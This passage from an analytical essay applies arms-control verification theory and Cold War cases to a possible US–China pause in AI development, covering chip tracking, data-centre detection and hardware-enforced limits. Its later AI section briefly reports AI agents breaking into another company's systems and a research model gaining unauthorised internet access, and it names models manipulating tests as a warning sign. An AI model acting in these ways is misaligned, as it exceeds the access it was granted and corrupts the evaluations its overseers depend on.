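The United States also sent the Soviet Union contradictory signals. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that a false belief about American anthrax work may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, according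 to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be right, since the messages might have influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made without being the reason it cheated.

Better information might not have changed the Soviet decision to run a secret germ weapons programme. The United States had given up its own germ weapons unilaterally, partly because it saw little military use for them. It didn't threaten to resume if others cheated, so it was not following a trigger strategy. A Soviet leader who fully believed the American statements could still have concluded that the United States would not respond to a secret programme by restarting its own.

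### Launchers that satellites could count

The two countries had much better evidence about long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections in both countries. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections themselves, because inspectors might learn about US warheads. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced an agreement in 1972, satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

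The agreement also limited launchers rather than missiles, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. This is the same remedy as the partial pause discussed earlier, in which A and B ban only the activities that leave evidence.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but concluded that it couldn't allow Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive factories. The Soviet Union had a similar worry, because it built the banned SS-20 missile in the same plant as the SS-25, a similar-looking missile that would remain legal.

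The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 solved the problem with narrower inspections. At a monitored plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides knew the system could miss some violations but judged it good enough.

Such access lasts only as long as the host allows it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a later treaty on strategic weapons. Countries had already abandoned the INF Treaty by then. A host that shuts out inspectors at least gives everyone a visible warning, unlike one that cheats in secret.

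### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) builds a general theory from this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. In their model, B can try to arm, with a small chance of success in each period. A can respond with war or an arms race, which is expensive for both. If B agrees not to arm, both save money, and A can share the gain by offering B better terms in their other disputes.

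B can stay closed, leaving A to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. Inspection makes A more likely to catch B trying to arm, but it may also show A where B is weak. An agreement must therefore let A see enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement.

The running example can show how these requirements conflict, in a simpler form than Coe and Vaynman's. Suppose inspections never find cheating when B is complying, and proof of cheating starts a permanent race. At the yearly discount factor of 0.86, B complies if inspections would expose cheating in at least 17% of periods. But what A learns from inspections also helps it in a race, raising its average payoff there above 0. A could then advance by surprise and enter the race with B's secrets, so it keeps the agreement only if its average payoff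 in that race would be no more than 0.83.

| What A gains in a race from each 10 points of detection | Detection rate needed to deter B | Highest rate at which A keeps the agreement | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 83% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 17% | 42% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 17% | 21% | Barely |
| 0.6 | 17% | 14% | No |

In the last row, both sides would still gain from mutual restraint, but no level of inspection supports it. Inspections loose enough to be safe for B would let B cheat, and inspections strict enough to prevent cheating would tempt A to exploit them.

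Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was for B to arm. With perfect monitoring, A would see any breach at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. However, they assume that B is unlikely to finish arming within one period of the model, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a breakout that succeeds almost as soon as it begins.

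The trade-off is usually harsher for a closed state. When the military runs the relevant sites and the government hides its weaknesses, each visit by inspectors may expose something valuable. Inspectors learn little that outsiders didn't already know in a country where private firms own the sites and a free press reports on the economy and the armed forces. A closed state therefore has the most to lose from inspection, although it is also the state that most needs inspecting. During the Cold War the United States generally asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them, which Coe and Vaynman attribute partly to the difference in openness.

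Open states have secrets too. In 1991, after the Soviet germ programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. A government might likewise object to inspections of AI data centres to protect its own secrets.

### How well the theory fits the cases

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the disarmament of Iraq, the naval and land armaments of the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War. Together, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries.

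Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. He had reason to fear the inspectors even with no weapons to hide, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. But American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. US intelligence had almost no direct evidence of active programmes, but Iraq had been so good at concealment before that the lack of evidence did little to reduce suspicion in the years leading up to the invasion of 2003.

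Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, which took years in an open yard. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on them would have required inspectors. The British feared that inspectors would find their military stores nearly empty, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The United States, though an open society, worried that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

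These cases support the theory best where officials wrote down their fears at the time, as the British did. The INF case is less clear. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal became possible because both sides came to see the trade-off as mild. But new leaders had also taken power in Moscow, and they may have accepted inspections because they wanted the treaty more than their predecessors had. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership can make agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman also believe that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is hard to test because Washington had other reasons to distrust Saddam.

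The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments sometimes sign agreements that fail both the theory's tests and those of repeated games. Nobody could monitor the convention well enough to deter cheating. The United States signed because it wanted to be rid of germ weapons anyway, and the Soviet Union signed because it didn't intend to comply. Signatures on an agreement to pause AI development would be similarly weak evidence that the pause could hold.

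### How often to inspect

In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game theorists to study how inspectors should use limited resources. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) sets out the basic problem, in which an inspector decides whether to check and a state decides whether to comply.

In the following example, a check detects 80% of violations and produces a false alarm 10% of the time when the state is complying. An undetected violation gives the state a payoff of 2 and the inspector −10. A detected one gives the state −3 and the inspector −5, because the inspector would rather have prevented it. A false alarm gives each of them −2. The table shows their average payoffs, with the inspector's first.

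| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | −0.2, −0.2 | −6, −2 |
| **Inspector doesn't check** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

If the state were certain to comply, the inspector would not check, to avoid false alarms, much as an observer won't give up anything to look at a rival it fully trusts. But if the inspector never checked, the state would cheat. In the only equilibrium, both act at random. The inspector checks 53% of the time, which makes complying and cheating equally attractive to the state. The state cheats 5% of the time, which is just often enough to make checking worthwhile.

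The inspector can do better by announcing the plan. If it commits to checking slightly more than 53% of the time, the state's best choice is always to comply. The inspector's average loss falls from 0.48 to about 0.11, and the state is practically no worse off. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) pointed out that only the inspector can use this advantage. The state has promised to comply, so it can't announce that it will sometimes cheat.

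The announcement must give the odds of an inspection but not the dates. It must also bind the inspector, who would otherwise be tempted to skip inspections once the state was complying. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, imagines a roulette wheel or another device that selects inspections with a probability the state can verify.

Even an announced plan has a weakness if the number of visits is fixed and the state can count them. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem in 1962. Suppose that an inspector has one visit in two years, a visit always catches a violation in progress, and the state wants to commit one violation. The state gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector loses 1 if the state succeeds and 0.5 if the state is caught. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in the first year with a probability of one-third, whether or not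 it announces that probability.

The state cheats at some point 78% of the time without an announcement and 33% of the time with one. With an announcement, it cheats only in the second year, after the inspector has used up the visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an average frequency of inspections and leave the timing to a public random draw, so that the state would never know it was safe from inspection.

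### Finding a breach, judging it and responding

Inspections deter cheating only if a state loses something by being caught. Suppose the state in the one-period example lost nothing when an inspector found a violation. Even if the inspector checked every time, the state would gain 0.4 on average by cheating and lose 0.2 by complying, so no announced frequency of inspection could deter it.

The response to the Soviet germ programme was weak in this way. Western governments had an excellent witness from 1989, but the programme continued until at least March 1992. Washington complained repeatedly, although the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually slow to call out violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Part of the difficulty was in Moscow, where Soviet officers habitually lied to the Politburo, Gorbachev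 was losing control of the country, and Yeltsin seems to have thought a decree would be enough. A penalty aimed at B's leaders may not stop a programme they can't control.

How much a breach matters does not depend only on its size. The Soviet programme was enormous, but its delivery systems could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. They threatened Europe and China, while American nuclear forces remained intact. Although the United States learned of the violation nearly two decades late, it therefore still had the means to defend itself.

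The naval treaties worked despite poor evidence about small breaches for a similar reason. Britain's Admiralty knew that spies would miss a ship slightly over the tonnage limit, but it judged that such a ship would make little difference. A breach large enough to matter would take years to build and would become known in time for a response. *Timely inspection and deterrence* formalizes this as a "critical time" within which inspectors must find a violation, much like the response window in a pause.

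A pause in AI development could therefore work despite some undetected cheating if small breaches gave B little advantage and large ones took a long time. But if a small secret project could produce a decisive lead, the naval and Soviet cases would provide little reassurance. In the Soviet case, the injured side survived a long delay because the weapons were not decisive.

### The breaches nobody found

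Historians can study only the violations that were discovered. A laboratory director exposed the Soviet germ programme by defecting. In Iraq, Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, and the world learned about weapons work that inspectors had missed for years. If neither man had defected, both countries' records might show far fewer violations.

The number of known violations can't show how often countries cheat or how good monitoring is. Ten known breaches could mean that countries cheated ten times and inspectors caught all of them, or that they cheated fifty times and inspectors caught one in five. Recent years also look more compliant than they were, because some breaches take decades to surface.

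Comparisons between open and closed states have another bias. If journalists, courts and former officials expose more of an open state's violations, its known record may look worse than that of a closed state that cheats more often. And if Coe and Vaynman are right, many of the agreements that would have been hardest to monitor were never signed, so the survival rate of past treaties probably overstates the chances that an unusually hard-to-monitor agreement would survive.

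## What can be seen of AI development in the United States and China

When the theory is applied to AI, the United States is the obvious choice for the transparent side, A, and China for the opaque side, B. These roles fit the two countries' data centres fairly well, but they fit what companies do inside them much less well.

### What outsiders know about each country

The best public figures are for hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners, so the figures can't rule out a hidden stock in either country.

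Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. It relied on satellite images, permits and company documents, and foreigners can get hold of the last two more easily in the United States than in China. A 2023 estimate of the number of large data centres worldwide was probably too low, partly because it missed Chinese ones.

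Chinese companies are more open with model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run and test them, while the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights private. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A released model shows what its developer could do some months ago, but not what the developer is training now.

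Outsiders know little about the stronger models that American companies haven't released, and often hear of them only when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The main evidence for both pauses is OpenAI's own account. Officials in Beijing would have had trouble telling whether training had stopped.

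American AI staff do speak publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. But giving views on risk is very different from exposing a secret project. Some American work is also closed to the American public. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

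The Chinese government has a better view of Chinese companies than foreigners do. The Carnegie Endowment describes a system of mandatory registration and testing of AI models, part of what it calls the world's most extensive AI regulations. However, China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, and Beijing has no duty to share what it learns with Washington.

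The pause is less valuable if both sides are hard to see. In the earlier calculations, only alarms about B, here China, could start a race by mistake. Suppose China also has noisy evidence about the United States, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 50%. If both sides race after every alarm, false alarms about China reduce the average payoff by 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, and false alarms about the United States reduce it by another 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. Each side averages at most about 0.69, compared with 0.80 if everyone could see what the United States was doing.

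### Finding hidden data centres

The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size, which researchers often measure in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, although the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, so such a site stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

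Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The sample of small sites was tiny.

Lowering the standard for suspicion would catch smaller sites but raise the false-alarm rate. In the United States, millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a site with 100 chips. If a search covered a million of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false leads. Electricity records help with larger sites, because data centres draw power at a steady rate day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the records are available only if the utilities cooperate. Satellites can collect images without anyone's permission, so they are more useful than electricity records for monitoring a closed state.

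Deliberate concealment makes AI development harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A state might even put such sites under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal underwater sites, a question nobody had seriously investigated before.

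How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement bans. Published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three such limits if each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Can satellites find an unconcealed site? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
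|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A stricter agreement is harder to monitor. Under the highest limit, any site that could break the agreement within a year would be large enough to find unless B concealed it well. Under the lowest limit, satellites would probably miss a site that could break it in a month, and the time left to respond may be too short for even a good search to help.

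### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small data centres. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced manufacturing machines.

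Under such a system, each country would declare its existing chips and inspectors would count them. Every new chip would be tracked from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten add that countries would have to stop production at any factory that nobody could track. China would therefore have to let inspectors into the plants that make its own AI chips or shut those plants down.

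Chip tracking can make a pause more stable even if it never raises an alarm. If B can hide only a small number of chips, its secret project will be slower, giving A more time to respond. But the count must be very accurate. If the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China were all about as powerful as H100s, a site with 10,000 of them would account for less than 1% of the total, so a 1% error in the count could hide it.

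Inspectors with cameras could start counting chips immediately, but they would need access to the data centres. Chips could instead report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world. Both countries could see the same reports immediately, and no foreigner would have to enter the building. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its reports. If B extracted the key, it could make a chip in a secret data centre report that it was in a permitted one, and the reports would no longer show whether B was complying.

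### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records all the work its chips do and shows that too little chip time is left over for a banned training run. Inspectors then repeat part of the declared work and compare the results.

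Inspectors can catch cheating by repeating a small sample of jobs. If B had to disguise a banned run as 100 ordinary jobs, and inspectors repeated 2% of all jobs at random, they would have an 87% chance of picking at least one disguised job. False alarms should be rare, because honestly reported jobs will give nearly the same result when repeated. But the inspectors would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve. Measuring a chip's power use from outside reveals fewer secrets, but a well-resourced state could probably disguise its work from such measurements.

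Another method reduces what B can gain by cheating rather than its chance of escaping notice. The agreement could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the connections but wouldn't need to see B's code.

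Experts disagree about how soon these methods could be ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* puts more weight on access, arguing that inspectors who could question staff, examine equipment and use AI to search company records would make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. This is convincing for companies that let inspectors in, but it doesn't help with data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

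### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Staff can reveal a site that satellites miss. Leaks are rare and bring bad news, and that kind of signal supports cooperation best. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can cover many kinds of violation, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective.

The chance of a leak grows with the size of the project. If each of 200 workers independently had a 0.5% chance per year of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63%. With 20 workers, it would be about 10%. If fear of punishment cut each worker's chance to a tenth of that, the chance for 200 workers would also be about 10%. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to reveal more about an open country than a closed one. They may also speak up too late, as in the Soviet germ weapons programme.

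An agreement could make scientists more likely to report violations by giving them a lawful way to do so to an international body and protecting them if they did. Without such an agreement, a worker who told a foreign government about a secret programme would risk prosecution in either country.

Spies and intercepted messages may give A better evidence than any public method, but they raise the problems of private evidence again. Koopmanschap and Barten note that public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies can find when they combine all their methods. The overall detection rates for China and the United States are therefore unknown.

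Combining weak methods helps less than it might seem. Suppose satellites and informants each raise an alarm in 5% of years if B complies and in 30% if it cheats, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens if both sides race after either alarm, only after both, or only after an inspection confirms an alarm. The last case has only one source of alarms, and inspectors find proof 80% of the time if B is cheating and never if it isn't.

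| Response | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Best average payoff | Lowest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race after either alarm | 9.75% | 51% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Race only after both alarms | 0.25% | 9% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Race only if an inspection confirms one source's alarm | 0% | 24% | 1 | 0.81 |

At a yearly discount factor of 0.86, the inspection is the best of the three. It also lets A use secret intelligence without revealing it, because A can name the site it wants inspected. But B must not be able to empty the site before the inspectors arrive, and A must not be able to use inspections to spy on B's other secrets.

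### Research that needs few chips

Work on a better training method might need only a few researchers and a modest number of computers, so it could leave almost no physical evidence, unlike a large training run. Some proposals therefore include interviews with researchers and records of where they work. These could show that a group of leading scientists had disappeared from public life, but not whether any of them had come up with a useful idea.

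A ban on research would therefore depend on countries' own fear of the technology, or on insiders willing to report violations. A ban on large training runs, which would be a partial pause of the kind described earlier, is easier to enforce because a new method becomes most dangerous when used at scale.

Research can gradually make that ban less effective. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year as methods improved, a project that required 100,000 chips at the start would need only 10,000 after a little over three years, which is near the size at which satellites begin to miss it. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of monitoring. The countries could lower the limit on training runs as methods improved, but each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under the agreement.

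AI that does research could make AI development easier or harder to detect. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Thousands of AI systems doing research would need many more chips than a small human team, so they would be harder to hide. But from outside, their work might look much like an ordinary service that answers customers' questions. Inspectors would have to check how companies use their finished models as well as how they train new ones.

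### Agreements built into chips

Inspectors can find a breach only after it has begun. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie consider chips with an extra processor that resists tampering. This processor could report what the chip was doing or block banned work. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement, one that only verifies compliance and one whose rules the chips enforce.

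Their model has two rivals. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth U, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Let r be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that whoever cheats first would win if it didn't. Neither side gains by cheating if

U × (1 − r) × w < 1.

If U is 1.5 and r is 10%, w must be below 74%, which gives the odds of about 3 to 1. If B saw every American advance at once, the United States would gain no head start by cheating, so w would be about 50% and the condition would hold. The condition is harder for China to meet, because a hidden Chinese project could build up a lead.

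Monitoring reduces that lead. Suppose a cheater would win 90% of the time if it went undetected and 50% of the time if its rival caught it early. The last column of the table, derived from the model, shows how often monitoring must succeed.

| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe (r) | w must be below | Share of attempts that A must catch early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 40% |
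| 2 | 10% | 56% | 86% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | Even 100% is not enough |

The second row is close to the 32% that deterred cheating in Gan's example. But the result depends heavily on how much a country values winning, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that want as many resources as possible and states that mainly want to keep what they have. They based their 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

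The paper also misstates when monitoring becomes unnecessary. It says no one would cheat, even if sure of winning, once the risk of catastrophe exceeded 1/U, but its own inequality puts the limit at 1 − 1/U. For a U of 1.5, the limit is therefore 33%, not 67%, so the agreement is more stable than the paper suggests. For a U of 3, it is 67%, not 33%, so the agreement is less stable.

Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, each side can respond as soon as it discovers a breach by the other. This keeps w fairly close to 50%. But both sides still have large numbers of chips with no built-in limits, so if the agreement failed, they could begin a very fast and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might discourage cheating.

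When the chips enforce the rules, a country can't cheat unless it defeats the mechanism. If it succeeds, it gains a bigger advantage than it would without chip enforcement, because its rival's chips are still restricted. Altering chips one at a time would be slow, but a software flaw might unlock a huge number at once. Chip enforcement would therefore replace breaches that are easy to start and easy to answer with breaches that are rare but possibly decisive. If B can't be monitored, much depends on whether A could quickly unlock its own chips after an alarm.

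Both countries would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each chip, one made by each side, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. They also propose testing one finished device in every thousand. If testers always recognised a compromised device, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Older chips without the mechanism would still need to be counted. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version of the technology could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips.

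The model leaves out some important differences between outcomes. A state would probably rather lose to another state than to an uncontrolled AI, and if so, racing is more attractive than it is in the model. In the model, any discovered breach also ends the agreement, but in practice a country caught in a small violation might save the agreement by accepting stricter inspections. A country that is ahead may not want to join, though the other side could offer concessions to persuade it.

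### The demand that a pause include China

Anthropic made verification a condition before the debate of September 2026 began. In a June report, it said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Anthropic added that a real pause would need agreement among major companies in several countries, notably the United States and China. An analysis from Fudan University in China also described the proposal as conditional and collective. In an interview for 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, Amodei said that all relevant players, "including geopolitical adversaries", would have to agree and that the pause would have to be verifiable. He doubted that China would act responsibly during a pause.

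In the September essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something milder than a pause. He wanted companies to slow down enough to make their models safe, starting with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called a pause infeasible and undesirable. It supported coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

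Export controls help an agreement by leaving China with fewer chips to hide, which would slow a secret project. But they also hurt it by making American calls for restraint look self-serving. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) cites Chinese experts who see the proposed slowdown as another way to contain China.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Singer thinks this could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the terms used earlier, China would then move from a prisoner's dilemma towards a trust dilemma, and a pause would need less monitoring. Leicht notes that American companies haven't yet agreed on what a slower pace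 means. This is a more basic difficulty, because without a clear limit neither side can tell a breach from permitted work. Singer adds that the science of verification is still new.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) tries to avoid an argument over speed by proposing that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would make both slow down or pause. These include AI doing more of its own research, models trying to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who previously worked on international rules against money laundering, argues that the countries wouldn't need to trust each other as long as cheating was likely enough to be discovered and the consequences serious enough to deter it.

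This is close to what the theory recommends, and a narrow agreement about shared dangers should be easier to reach than a broad one. But most of the warning signs appear inside a company, where the other country can't see them. If either country had to stop whenever it reported a dangerous result, it would have a reason not to report it. Of the signs that Wagman lists, computing power is the easiest to check from outside. Wagman notes that the evaluators Amodei wants would solve the problem inside a company but not between rivals. An American evaluator's report might reassure Americans without convincing the Chinese government.

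Other proposals focus on preparing for an agreement that governments don't yet want. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and verification methods. The Center for American Progress urged the two countries to use their leaders' September meeting to begin creating time for safety work. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more doubtful about the two leaders but didn't rule out progress.

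Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on verification methods together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. They group the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and warn that some are much more developed than others. Joint research matters because evidence is public only if both sides accept the method that produced it. Even a perfect American sensor would be of little use if China believed it was a spying device or gave false readings.

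### What the two governments have agreed

The two leaders have made limited agreements since the September proposals. After their Washington summit that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

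President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord with American technology companies. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the terms amount to telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Outside audits could make American companies easier to monitor, but only if the results reach people in China who believe them.

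Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

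None of these announcements commits either country to pause training or admit inspectors. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check, because each side would have to see how the other's commanders used their software. The incident channel could be more useful. If an American alarm had an innocent explanation, China could offer it within hours, before the United States reacted. But China could offer the same explanation if it were cheating, so the United States would still need a way to check it.
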